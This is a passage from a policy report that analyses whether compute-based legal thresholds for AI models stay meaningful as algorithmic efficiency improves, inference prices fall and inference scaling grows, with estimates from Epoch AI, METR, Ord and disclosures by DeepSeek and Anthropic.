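A lawmaker setting a threshold needs a third comparison, of how many operations the old and new methods need to match the old model. The new methods would do this in an even smaller run, where scale-dependent methods help less. If the gain in Davidson's example keeps falling at the same rate for smaller runs, the 2026 methods would match the 2025 model with about 4.8 × 10^24 operations, a gain of only 2.1-fold. A company could then truthfully report a 3.3-fold efficiency gain in a year when the compute needed for last year's abilities had only halved.

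This correction strengthens the case for fixed thresholds, because the compute needed for a given capability falls below them more slowly than companies' own figures would suggest. Nobody has published the data needed to measure the difference. Epoch AI assumed in its 2025 estimate that the required compute falls at the same rate at every scale, because it had too few models to test whether it does.

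### How long a tenfold fall takes

If the compute needed for an ability falls by a factor of k each year, it falls tenfold in ln(10) ÷ ln(k) years. If k is 3, an ability that needs 10^26 operations today will need 10^25 in about 2.1 years. If k is 6, the same drop takes about 1.3 years.

The table applies the formula to the main estimates. The last column gives the number of operations a developer would need in December 2026 to reach an ability that took 10^26 operations in October 2023, when President Biden's executive order introduced that threshold.

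| Yearly fall | Basis | Time from 10^26 to 10^25 | Operations needed in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8-fold | Slow end of the 2024 interval, Ho and colleagues | 4.0 years | 1.7 × 10^25 |
| 2.1-fold | Reconstruction from separate innovations, Gundlach and colleagues | 3.1 years | 1.0 × 10^25 |
| 2.7-fold | Central estimate for pretraining to 2023, Ho and colleagues | 2.3 years | 4.7 × 10^24 |
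| 3-fold | Round figure in common use | 2.1 years | 3.4 × 10^24 |
| 6-fold | Central estimate for leading models, Ho and colleagues (2025) | 1.3 years | 4.0 × 10^23 |
| 9-fold | Most efficient models at each date, Ho and colleagues (2025) | 1.0 year | 1.1 × 10^23 |

Even at the slowest of these rates, an ability that took 10^26 operations to train when the executive order came out would now take about a sixth as many. On any of these estimates, then, the American threshold has lost most of its original meaning as a marker of ability. How much it has lost is uncertain, because the entries in the table's last column differ by a factor of about 150.

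The bottom rows are the most doubtful because they extend a rate estimated over a few years to reductions of 250-fold or more, down to 10^23 operations. Gains that depend on scale should weaken as training compute shrinks. The ability is also hypothetical, since nobody had a model trained with 10^26 operations in October 2023. The rows near the top involve smaller reductions, so they depend less on extrapolating the rate.

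### What a run at the threshold costs

Improvements in chips also lower the cost of reaching an ability. Developers rarely publish the cost of a training run, but anyone can estimate it from a chip's speed and its rental price:

cost = operations ÷ (rated speed × share of that speed achieved × 3,600 seconds) × price per chip-hour

The Nvidia A100 is rated at 312 trillion operations per second. If it sustains 40% of that speed during training, each chip performs about 4.5 × 10^17 operations an hour, and a run of 10^26 operations takes about 223 million chip-hours. At an assumed 2023 rental price of $1.50 per chip-hour, that run costs about $330 million, and a run at the European threshold of 10^25 operations costs about $33 million.

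The cost depends a good deal on the assumed speed and price. At half the rated speed and $1 an hour, the run at 10^26 costs about $180 million. At 30% of the rated speed and $2 an hour, it costs about $590 million. All these figures cover only the chips for the final run, not staff, failed attempts or the many smaller experiments that come before it.

Updating the cost requires assuming a rate of hardware progress. Gundlach and colleagues use Moore's law, the rule of thumb that computing hardware doubles in performance about every two years, which gives a 32-fold gain in a decade, or 41% a year. If operations per dollar had improved at the same rate, they would have risen 2.9-fold between October 2023 and December 2026, and the $330 million run would now cost about $115 million.

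Rental prices need not follow Moore's law, because they also depend on demand for the chips. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd (2026) puts the 2026 revenue growth of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, at an annualised eightfold, and points out that more revenue gives them more money for compute. Demand growing at that pace could keep rental prices from falling. If operations per dollar improved at the Moore's law rate until October 2025 and then stopped, the run would cost about $170 million today.

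Ball points out that the $100 million cost floor in California's vetoed SB 1047 acts as a moving threshold. Under the central assumptions of these estimates, and if progress continues uninterrupted at the Moore's law rate, a run of 10^26 operations would cost less than $100 million from spring 2027. The floor would then have exempted some models that exceeded the compute threshold. Lawmakers who choose a dollar figure need to allow for a change of this size within a few years.

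Together, the two trends cut the cost of a given ability much faster than either does alone. If the number of operations needed falls threefold a year and the price per operation falls 1.41-fold, the cost falls 4.2-fold a year. An ability that took a $330 million training run in October 2023 would now take one of about $4 million. If the number of operations falls sixfold a year, the cost falls 8.5-fold and the run would now cost less than half a million dollars, although that figure is subject to the same doubts as the bottom rows of the table. Better algorithms account for most of the saving in both cases.

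### Whether AI is speeding up the fall

The data behind these rates end in 2023 for the first Epoch AI study and in 2025 for the second. Since then, AI systems have done a growing share of the work of improving AI, which could make the compute needed for a given capability fall faster than the rates in the table.

The most direct evidence comes from METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. From August to October 2026, its staff interviewed about fifteen people at Anthropic and examined internal data on test scores, training compute and the use of AI tools. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before.

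According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a summary of the assessment, METR's main measure was Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which puts many tests on one scale in the same way as the 2025 study. Scores on it had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. When METR added models from other companies, the factor fell to 1.4. METR would not be surprised if the true factor were 1.3 or 3. It was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the speedup, and guessed that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of it.

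Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* why a doubling of overall progress implies a larger change in algorithmic progress. Overall progress comes from more training compute and better algorithms, so if compute keeps growing at its old pace, algorithms have to supply the whole increase. She estimates that algorithmic gains would have to grow about 2.5 to 3 times as fast as before. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and was giving her own views.

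The 2025 study's equation gives a similar answer. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute used for notable models grew 4.1-fold a year. With s at 0.168, that growth adds 0.24 to ability each year, and better algorithms add 0.30. The total of 0.54 is close to the 0.55 that Ho and colleagues measured among leading models. To double that yearly gain without faster growth in compute, algorithms would have to add 0.83 a year, 2.8 times as much as before.

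Taken literally, 0.83 a year means the compute needed for a given ability falls about 140-fold a year, or tenfold in less than six months. That is hard to believe. Davidson mentions only rumours of tenfold yearly gains at AI companies, and even those probably use the most favourable of his comparisons. More likely, some of the improvement in test scores came from sources that don't reduce the training compute for every ability, such as reinforcement learning aimed at the kinds of task in the tests. METR limits its conclusion to well-specified tasks. With the lower factor of 1.4, the compute needed would fall twentyfold a year, or tenfold in about nine months.

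Others dispute that AI caused most of the acceleration, or any of it. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist (2024) responded to METR's assessment with a simpler explanation. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models trained with large-scale reinforcement learning, while Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025. On this view, Anthropic made the same one-time step about a year later, and coding assistants contributed little. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* supports the first part of the argument, dating a 90% acceleration in the best scores to April 2024, roughly when reasoning models emerged.

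Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, accepts that AI contributed to the acceleration but thinks METR gave it too much credit. Researchers need chips to test their ideas, so a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more chips. In the model he uses, software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45. Doubling labour alone would make progress 1.46 times as fast, while doubling both would make it twice as fast. After allowing for the extra chips, he puts AI's share of the acceleration below 50%. The operations a company uses for experiments do not count towards the training total of the resulting model, so a company can use a great deal of compute to find methods that keep its models below a threshold.

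If nostalgebraist is right, the faster rate may hold steady or fade as developers exhaust the gains from reinforcement learning. If AI assistance is the main cause, the rate could keep rising as the assistants improve. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

Newer data from OpenAI suggest that reinforcement learning is not the whole explanation, at least at that company. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed figures that OpenAI published for 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of its own code. From 2022 to early 2026, the logarithm of perplexity, a standard form of pretraining loss, fell by about 0.022 a year. Since February 2026 it has fallen by about 0.156 a year, about seven times as fast. Kaplan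 points out that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, which comes afterwards.

OpenAI's figures do not give a rate of efficiency gain on their own, because a lower loss can come from larger runs as well as better methods. A METR staff member quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) thinks compute efficiency is a very large part of the recent acceleration in AI research. Anthropic's disclosure that most of its 2026 models took under 10^26 operations also suggests this. METR's staff saw Anthropic's internal estimates of its algorithmic progress, which would directly show the yearly rate at one leading company, but Anthropic redacted them from the published assessment. It said its redactions were meant to avoid helping other AI developers move faster.

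## Falling prices for running models and what they mean for a training threshold

AI companies rarely disclose how efficiently they train their models, but they publish what they charge for using them. Much of the public case that AI is getting cheaper rests on these prices for inference, or running a trained model. Companies usually quote them per million tokens, where a token is a fragment of text usually a little shorter than a word. The best-known claim is that the price of a given level of ability falls tenfold a year. That was about right for the cheapest models until 2024, but more recent measurements show a slower decline, and a fall in the price of running models is weak evidence about the compute needed to train them. Cheap inference still matters for training thresholds because it lets people get more out of a model trained with few operations.

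### Where the tenfold figure comes from

The figure comes largely from *Welcome to LLMflation* (Appenzeller, 2024), a post on the website of Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies. Appenzeller found the cheapest model each month that scored at least 42 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. In November 2021 only GPT-3 qualified, at $60 per million tokens. Three years later a Llama model with 3 billion parameters qualified at $0.06, a thousandfold fall, or tenfold a year. For a score of at least 83, which GPT-4 was the first to reach in March 2023, the price fell 62-fold in about 20 months, or roughly twelvefold a year. Appenzeller warned that developers may have trained on the test's questions and that the decline might slow.

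OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gave the same rate of tenfold a year in his essay *Three Observations*, published in February 2025. His example was a fall of about 150-fold in the price per token between GPT-4 in early 2023 and GPT-4o in mid-2024. Price data compiled by Epoch AI show only a fivefold fall between those models, from $37.50 to $7.50 per million tokens. Altman was probably thinking of GPT-4o mini, a smaller model that OpenAI released two months after GPT-4o. It cost $0.26, which is 144 times less than GPT-4. GPT-4o mini was a fair substitute for GPT-4 in some respects, since it scored 48% on a set of hard mathematics problems where an early version of GPT-4 scored 23%. The fall to GPT-4o works out at about fourfold a year and the fall to GPT-4o mini at about fortyfold, so neither supports a rate of tenfold.

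### Fixing a score and tracking the cheapest model

Most of the studies use Appenzeller's basic method. The researcher picks a test and a score, lists the models that reach that score in order of release, and keeps each one that is cheaper than all those before it. Fitting a straight line to the logarithms of the remaining prices over time gives the yearly rate of price decline.

In 2025, Epoch AI tracked how the price of reaching a given score fell on six tests, using several scores for each. On GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, GPT-4 scored 33% at a price of $37.50 per million tokens in March 2023. GPT-4 Turbo then matched that score at $15, followed by Mistral Large at $6, Claude 3 Haiku at $0.50, Gemini 1.5 Flash at $0.13 and, in December 2024, Microsoft's Phi-4 at $0.12. The first and last prices imply a 27-fold fall per year. Epoch AI's fitted line gives 40-fold, because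 it starts at $53 and ends at $0.08. With only six prices, the result depends a good deal on the method.

Across all the tests and scores, prices fell 9-fold to 900-fold per year, with a median of 50-fold. The fastest falls began after January 2024, and Epoch AI was unsure whether they would last. It later became more doubtful of the whole study, noting in a footnote to *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) that the study left out reasoning models and was probably unusually vulnerable to developers tuning their models to the tests.

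Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2025), a chapter of its annual AI Index, reports that the price of matching GPT-3.5 on MMLU fell from $20 in November 2022 to $0.07 in October 2024, more than 280-fold "in approximately 18 months". Those dates are 23 months apart, so the price fell about nineteenfold per year, rather than the more than fortyfold that 18 months would imply. This widely quoted figure rests on the same data as Epoch AI's table, which includes both prices, so it is not independent confirmation.

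Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, improved on the method by pricing whole tests. They multiplied the tokens each model used on a test by the price per token at the time, so a model with cheap tokens can still be expensive if it reasons at length. They found that from April 2024 to November 2025, the price of a given score fell 5.3-fold a year on GPQA Diamond and 11.7-fold a year on AIME, a set of competition mathematics problems. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests models on real software problems, the central estimate was a 4.7-fold fall a year, but the 90% interval ran from a price rise to a 32-fold fall. Overall, they found that prices fell five- to tenfold a year for the models that offered the best value, and just over half as fast when every model was included.

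The rate also depended on ability. The price of a given score on GPQA Diamond fell 31-fold a year among the highest-scoring models but only 1.7-fold among the lowest-scoring ones. Prices for new abilities start high and fall quickly, leaving less room for further declines as the abilities age.

### Prices in 2026

The most recent estimate is much lower than tenfold. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) estimates that the price of a model of constant ability fell about 40% a year, or 1.7-fold, from January 2025 to July 2026. The paper matched 21,024 list prices to a scale of ability built from 4,605 test scores. It then used the technique that statistical agencies apply to computers, which improve so fast that a simple average of prices is misleading. The estimated fall ranged from 29% to 59% a year, depending on which tests were used and how errors in the ability scores were handled.

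Zhu's index covers the full range of models on sale, while the earlier studies followed the cheapest model at each score, and he expects the two to differ. But even the lowest prices in his data fell more slowly than those studies found.

The list prices of existing models fell by only about 7% a year. The rest of the decline came from new models that offered more ability for a similar price, so it was uneven. Half of it came in February and September 2025, because of releases such as DeepSeek's R1 and OpenAI's smaller GPT-5 models, and the index did not fall from January to July 2026.

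In September OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Sol, which it says nearly matches GPT-6 Astra at a fifth of the price, according to eChai Ventures' *AI agents* (2026), a reading list for company founders. In October Anthropic released Claude Haiku 5.5, which is about 75% cheaper to run than Haiku 4.5, from a year earlier. Prices fall in steps, so the flat prices in the first half of 2026 may have been a pause.

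Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, found that prices halve about every 1.1 years among the cheapest class of models and every 1.55 years in the middle class, but follow no steady trend among flagship models. Reasoning models cost on average 31.5 times as much per token as other models. These figures compare classes of product without adjusting for differences in ability.

| Study | Period | What it tracks | Yearly fall in price |
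|---|---|---|---|
| Appenzeller | November 2021 to November 2024 | Cheapest model at a fixed MMLU score, per token | 10- to 12-fold |
| Epoch AI | November 2021 to February 2025 | Cheapest model at fixed scores on six tests, per token, without reasoning models | 9- to 900-fold, median 50-fold |
| Stanford HAI | November 2022 to October 2024 | Cheapest model at GPT-3.5's MMLU score, per token | About 19-fold |
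| Gundlach and colleagues | April 2024 to November 2025 | Best-value models at a given score, per test run | 5- to 10-fold |
| Zhu | January 2025 to July 2026 | All models on sale at constant ability, per token | About 1.7-fold |

Estimates of the price decline are smaller in more recent and more careful studies. Tenfold is still a fair estimate of how fast the price of a newly reached score falls, but a poor estimate of how fast the average customer's price falls.

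### Price, cost and compute

The price of a task depends on four things:

price = tokens × operations per token × cost per operation ÷ (1 − margin)

The number of tokens depends on how long the model reasons, and the number of operations per token depends mostly on the model's size. The cost per operation depends on chips and software. Appenzeller, for example, expected developers to move from 16-bit to 4-bit numbers, which take less computing, and estimated that this would cut the cost by a factor of four or more. The margin is the share of the price left after the company pays for computing, and it depends on competition.

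A change in any of the four can move the price, but a change in the margin can also offset changes in the others. If a company with a 40% margin halves its costs and keeps its price the same, its margin rises to 70%. Competition pushes companies to pass such savings on to customers, and Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance* (2026) describes leading models as now so close in ability that companies compete more on cost.

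Gundlach and colleagues tried to isolate the part of the price decline that comes from better algorithms. They looked at open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Many companies host these models, so their margins should be thin. The price of reaching a given score on GPQA Diamond fell 4.6-fold a year among the best-value open models. Computing hardware gets about 30% cheaper a year, a 1.43-fold drop, and dividing by that leaves 3.2-fold. The same calculation for AIME gives 3.3-fold. The AIME price fell 11.7-fold a year when closed models were included and 4.7-fold for open models alone, so margins and other commercial factors may account for the 2.5-fold difference.

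This threefold rate is similar to estimates of how fast the compute needed for pretraining falls. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) treats the two as agreeing and gives the inference figure half the weight in a combined estimate of efficiency. The agreement is reassuring, but the inference rate measures the operations needed to run a model, while the pretraining rate measures those needed to train it.

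Training compute affects the price of running a model only indirectly. A larger model takes more operations both to train and to run, but a developer can make a model smaller and train it for longer. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and was trained on about 300 billion tokens of text. By the usual approximation of six operations per parameter per token, its training took about 3.2 × 10^23 operations. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B has 8 billion parameters and was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, which gives 7.2 × 10^23 operations. In Epoch AI's data, GPT-3 cost $60 per million tokens at launch and scored 44 on MMLU, while the Llama model cost $0.10 and scored 71. The price was 600 times lower even though the Llama model used more than twice as much training compute.

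This was no accident. The philosopher Toby Ord sets out the incentive in an appendix to *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Ord, 2025). Leaving out constants, a model with N parameters, trained on D tokens and then used to write d answers of I tokens each, takes this much compute over its lifetime:

total ≈ N × D + later training + d × N × I

The number of parameters, N, affects the compute needed both to pretrain a model and to run it. With a trillion parameters, 10 trillion training tokens and answers of 1,000 tokens, running the model takes more total compute than pretraining it once it has produced more than 10 billion answers. Ord reports that commercial models usually pass that point. A company that expects heavy use can therefore save money by training a smaller model on more data, even if training costs more than it would for a larger model of the same ability. Cheap inference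 can be a sign that a developer used more training compute.

Training compute also rose while the price of running models fell. In the same 2025 chapter that reported the 280-fold price fall, Stanford HAI noted that the training compute of notable models was doubling about every five months, which is more than fivefold a year. Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026) found that it had continued to rise. A lawmaker who assumed that the compute needed for training falls tenfold a year, as prices have, rather than threefold would also be badly misled about the threshold of 10^26 operations. The gap between those two rates has compounded to a factor of about 40 since October 2023, when that number first appeared.

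### Price per token and price per finished task

Customers want finished work, which can be expensive even when tokens are cheap, because a model may use many of them. In an example from Gundlach and colleagues, if the price of inference falls tenfold but a slightly better score takes 100 times as much inference, the best available result costs ten times as much. The cost of running the best-scoring model on their three tests did rise, by between 3-fold and 18-fold a year depending on the test. OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task running its o3 model at a high setting on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles.

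The price of repeating a result that some model has already achieved still falls. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens in April 2025 to solve roughly 27% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In December, GPT-5.2 did as well with about 5 million. Each token cost more, but the total cost was still about three times lower. From cases like this, Epoch AI estimates that the cost of a given ability falls very roughly five- to tenfold a year.

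Others find the evidence mixed. Zhu reports an estimate by Emberson and Roodman that the cost of completing a task has fallen about thirteenfold a year since 2023. He could not establish any fall in cost per task from his own data, but he could not test their estimate either, because his data covered only 14 of the 87 best-value models on their list. He also had only one measurement of each model's token use, from mid-2026, and had to apply it to earlier months.

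Epoch AI cautions that small, cheap models, many of which are distilled from stronger ones, tend to do better on tests than on other work. The price of reaching a given test score may therefore fall more than the price of useful ability.

### Making a small training run act like a large one

Cheap inference weakens a training threshold when people use it to raise a model's performance. A user can have the model reason for longer, or write many answers and select the best one. Researchers call this inference scaling. Hooker discussed it in 2024 as one of several ways to improve a finished model, and Ord estimated how much training compute it might replace.

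He drew on two earlier studies of the trade-off. They suggest that ten times as much inference often improves performance as much as 3 to 10 times as much pretraining. Ord takes a value inside that range, which gives this rule of thumb:

effective training compute = training operations × (increase in inference)^0.7

Suppose a model is trained with 10^24 operations, a tenth of the European threshold. If a user gives it 10,000 times the usual inference, the formula gives 10^24 × 10^2.8, or about 6 × 10^26, which Ord rounds to 10^27. The model would then perform like one trained well above the American threshold but would still count as below the European threshold. The result is sensitive to the exponent. At the low end of the range, 0.5, the model would perform only as well as one trained with 10^26 operations, and at the high end it would match one trained with 10^28.

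By the same formula, a model trained with 10^25 operations (the European threshold) needs about 27 times the usual inference to perform like one trained with 10^26 (the American threshold) if the exponent is 0.7. If the exponent is 0.5, it needs 100 times the usual inference.

Falling prices make such increases affordable. If a normal answer has 1,000 tokens, a 10,000-fold increase means 10 million tokens. At GPT-4's launch price of $37.50 per million tokens, the answer would have cost $375. At the $0.26 that OpenAI charged for GPT-4o mini, it would cost $2.60. A company could not afford this for every question from millions of users, but someone with one important question could. Ord argues that a person with a single question could use trillions of tokens on it before the compute used to run the model rivalled the compute used to pretrain it.

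Ord expects inference scaling to help some tasks more than others, with the largest gains on problems whose answers a computer can check, such as programming and some mathematics, and on work that takes people a long time. He gives an extreme example from Go. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero had a rating of 3,055, about the level of a human professional, when it chose moves without searching ahead through possible moves. With search, the same network was rated 5,185, far beyond any human player. Most tasks, however, lack Go's exact rules and clear winner.

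Gundlach and colleagues found that about half of language models' measured progress on GPQA Diamond went along with higher spending per test run. Spending explained much less of the progress on mathematics and software tests, although Ord's argument would suggest the strongest effect there. They suggest that reinforcement learning had improved models on those tests without making them more expensive to run.

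### Plateaus, and what training still decides

The main limit on Ord's argument, as he acknowledges, is that many techniques for using more inference reach a plateau, after which additional computing adds nothing. He thought that someone who gave a GPT-4-level model 100,000 times the usual inference might waste most of it. Getting past a plateau takes research, but that research was moving fast. OpenAI had already shown o3 making use of 10,000 times as much computing as o1-mini, its smallest reasoning model. Ord also guessed that OpenAI's deep research tool, built on o3, might outperform a system pretrained with 10^26 operations, even though the tool was technically below that threshold.

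A model's training largely determines where its performance plateaus as inference increases. Epoch AI points out that reinforcement learning has let models do tasks that earlier ones could not do with any amount of inference, mostly by teaching them to use long reasoning well. If that training took a lot of compute, a threshold that counts reinforcement learning would still catch the models that benefit most from inference. But *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) describes the extra training as potentially producing large gains from a few examples and little compute.

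The amount of reinforcement learning a model needs is in dispute. Ord later compared two OpenAI charts for o1. In one, 100 times more inference raised the model's score on competition mathematics from about 20% to 80%. In the other, 100 times more reinforcement learning raised it from about 33% to 66%. He concluded that matching the gain from 100 times more inference would take 10,000 times more reinforcement learning. Epoch AI agrees that inference is often more efficient for tasks a model can already solve with more inference. But it doubts the figure of 10,000, because OpenAI had removed the numbers from the charts' axes and methods have improved since. In one comparison, a better training algorithm more than doubled the gains from extra compute.

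This dispute matters for thresholds because the FRONTIER Act would count operations spent on reinforcement learning but not those spent on answering users. If Ord is right, the uncounted operations improve performance more than the counted ones, at least on problems like these.

Newer results support the idea that inference can replace some pretraining. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) cites an experiment in which Qwen3-4B, an openly available model with 4 billion parameters, performed about as well as OpenAI's o3-mini at its high setting. The researchers had Qwen3-4B write many solutions and repeatedly combine them into better ones. By the usual approximation, a model of that size would need about 420 trillion tokens of training text to reach even the European threshold, far more than any developer is known to have used. The experiment does not prove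 that inference can make a model below a legal threshold perform like one above it, because OpenAI has not published o3-mini's training compute. The paper also says that developers can replace pretraining with inference only "within limits".

*Beyond Training* (2026) calls the idea that training compute determines ability "empirically false at the frontier". That is true if "determines" means that nothing else matters, but few defenders of thresholds claim that. The paper's practical conclusion is milder, that a training threshold is still useful for deciding which models to look at first but regulators also need rules for inference.

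Ord and *Comprehensive AI governance* draw different conclusions about how inference scaling affects the risk from open models, whose parameters anyone can download. Ord expects it to make them less dangerous. If a model needs 100 times the usual inference to do something harmful, whoever downloads it has to pay for that inference on every use, and the same chips can run only a hundredth as many copies. *Comprehensive AI governance* raises the concern that inference scaling narrows the gap between open and closed models, so that people with bad intentions could use an open one without having to get past a company's safeguards.

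If the cost of a given ability falls five- to tenfold a year, as Epoch AI estimates, a task that costs 100 times the normal amount today will cost the normal amount in two to three years. The protection Ord describes is therefore real but temporary. It lasts longer when someone has to rely on one particular model, because existing models get cheaper far more slowly than new ones arrive.

### Why a legal count cannot simply include inference

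Ord sees a basic problem with the obvious fix, which is to count inference operations toward the legal threshold. A training threshold regulates the models themselves, separating those that might be dangerous from those that are not. Inference depends on what each user does with a model, so a threshold that included it would regulate uses, and the same model could be above the threshold for one customer and below it for another.

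Counting all of a model's inference would not work either. By Ord's arithmetic, a model's total inference compute exceeds its pretraining compute after 10 billion ordinary answers. A total count would therefore measure how popular a model is, and a harmless chatbot with many users would cross the threshold before a dangerous model with few. A limit on the inference used for each answer would be more closely tied to ability, but a user can get around it by asking the same question thousands of times and picking the best reply.

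Timing is another obstacle. Developers can estimate training compute in advance, but nobody can say how much inference customers will use. If a model's parameters are published, nobody can count that inference afterwards either.

Ord suggests counting only training compute but setting two limits. The law would cover any model pretrained with more than 10^26 operations, and also any model above a lower limit, such as 10^24, whose developer had trained it further to benefit from large amounts of inference. He admits this makes the rule more complex and the boundary less clear. A regulator would have to decide which kinds of further training qualify. Most developers now use reinforcement learning to teach their models to reason, and if nearly all of these models qualify, the law would in effect have a single threshold of 10^24. And if the extra training takes as little compute as *A Theory of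 Inference Compute Scaling* suggests, someone else could do it after the developer releases the model.

Article 51 of the EU's AI Act refers to the cumulative compute used for a model's training. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, doubts that regulators can apply this wording to the source of a reasoning model's ability without stretching it "quite far". The threshold only creates a presumption, and the European Commission can also designate models below it, but Caputo expects the number to matter more in practice than this suggests. Regulators with limited staff need some way to choose which models to examine. If inference lets more companies reach the leading edge, regulators will also find it harder to keep track of them by name.

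A law can more easily count inference that happens inside training. A developer might use a lot of computing to have a model produce good answers, train the next model on them, and repeat, roughly as DeepMind did with AlphaGo Zero. Ord thinks operations used this way would reach the European threshold. He is more concerned about timing, because on his reading the AI Act requires oversight only once a company deploys the model in the EU. A company could go through many rounds of improvement before anyone outside knew how capable its best model had become.

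## Leading models trained below the legal thresholds

DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, was the first widely noticed model to come close to the frontier while staying under both legal thresholds. It matched GPT-4o, then OpenAI's main general-purpose model, on many of the tests in DeepSeek's technical report. The report also included unusually full figures on training.

### DeepSeek-V3 and R1

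DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens. The model has 671 billion parameters, but its mixture-of-experts design uses only about 37 billion of them for each token. By the usual approximation of six operations per active parameter per token, pretraining took 6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13), or about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the European threshold and a thirtieth of the American one. A model of the same size that used all its parameters for every token would have needed about 6 × 10^25 operations on the same data, well over the European threshold.

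The chip time DeepSeek reported is consistent with this estimate. The company trained V3 on 2,048 H800 chips, a version of Nvidia's H100 made for the Chinese market. Training took 2.788 million chip-hours, including 2.664 million for pretraining. Over the pretraining hours, 3.3 × 10^24 operations come to about 3.4 × 10^14 per second for each chip, or roughly 35% of its rated speed for 16-bit numbers, which is plausible for a large run.

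DeepSeek put the cost of its final training run at $5.576 million, assuming a rental price of $2 per chip-hour. Many people took this for the cost of developing the model, though DeepSeek had stated that it left out earlier research and experiments on architectures, algorithms and data. The figure also leaves out salaries and does not show what the company spent on its own chips. At the same cost per operation, a run at the European threshold would cost about $17 million and one at the American threshold about $170 million.

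Comparing V3 with GPT-4 also gives a rough estimate of how fast the compute needed for a given ability falls. Outside estimates put the training compute of GPT-4, released in March 2023, at about 2 × 10^25 operations. Twenty-one months later, V3 outperformed it with about a sixth as many, which implies a fall of nearly threefold a year. Since V3 was the better model, the true rate was probably somewhat higher.

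DeepSeek built its reasoning model R1, released in January 2025, by applying reinforcement learning to V3's pretrained parameters. In a paper published in *Nature* that September, it put the cost of this stage at $294,000. At $2 per chip-hour, that is 147,000 chip-hours, or about 5% of what V3 took. In *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* (2025), an article written with policy researchers at Google DeepMind, Epoch AI used a higher estimate for R1-Zero, a sister model to R1, putting its reinforcement learning at a fifth of V3's pretraining compute. Even on that estimate, pretraining and reinforcement learning together took fewer than 4 × 10^24 operations. R1-Zero's score on a 2024 competition mathematics exam rose from 10% to 71% during the reinforcement learning.

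Both models followed advances OpenAI had already released. GPT-4o came out seven months before V3, and o1-preview four months before R1. V3 and R1 show that companies can repeat a recent advance while staying far below the thresholds, which defenders of thresholds already accept. The defenders reply that new abilities appear first in the largest training runs. Only an advance made below the threshold by a company at the frontier would undermine that reply.

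### The leaders in 2025

Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, its first model able to reason at length before answering, in February 2025. Anthropic told Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, that the model "would not be considered a 10^26 FLOP model" and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, according to a note from Mollick that Willison (2025) reproduced on his blog. At DeepSeek's cost per operation, $30 million to $50 million would buy about 2 × 10^25 to 3 × 10^25 operations, which is above the European threshold and below the American one. Anthropic also told him that future models would be much bigger.

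OpenAI's GPT-5 used less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* explains that OpenAI focused on scaling up post-training, the stage after pretraining that includes reinforcement learning. Doing this with a model the size of GPT-4.5 would have taken too much time or too much compute for experiments. OpenAI was able to release GPT-5, a new state of the art, by August 2025. Epoch AI expected the dip to be temporary, and its best guess was that GPT-6 would use more training compute than GPT-4.5.

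Other companies were much further apart. Epoch AI estimated that xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10^26 operations, five times the American threshold. Moonshot's Kimi K2, released the same month, uses 32 billion parameters per token and trained on 15.5 trillion tokens, so its pretraining took about 3 × 10^24 operations. Grok 4 was the stronger model, but both were prominent, and the gap of more than 150-fold in compute between them shows that one can learn little from the number of operations without also knowing how the developer used them.

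### Anthropic's disclosure of December 2026

In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the loss figures that Cotra and Denain analysed. He suggested that laboratories use loss to set common limits on development. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December with his company's figures and objections to relying on loss alone. The exchange prompted the most complete statement any leading laboratory had made about its training compute.

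The statement came from Kaplan's article and from posts on X by McCandlish, the company's chief architect. McCandlish wrote that people tend to overestimate the compute needed to train Anthropic's models. He said that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that pushed the frontier of capabilities, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and many took considerably fewer. He thought this mattered for regulation and for efforts to slow the race between laboratories.

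机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report on the disclosure, summarises Kaplan's explanation that better algorithms have driven most of the growth in ability over the past few years, so total training compute is now a much worse guide to a model's ability than pretraining loss. Kaplan also forecast that if AI research keeps becoming more productive, a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without a single training run above 10^26 operations, even if it did nothing to slow its own research.

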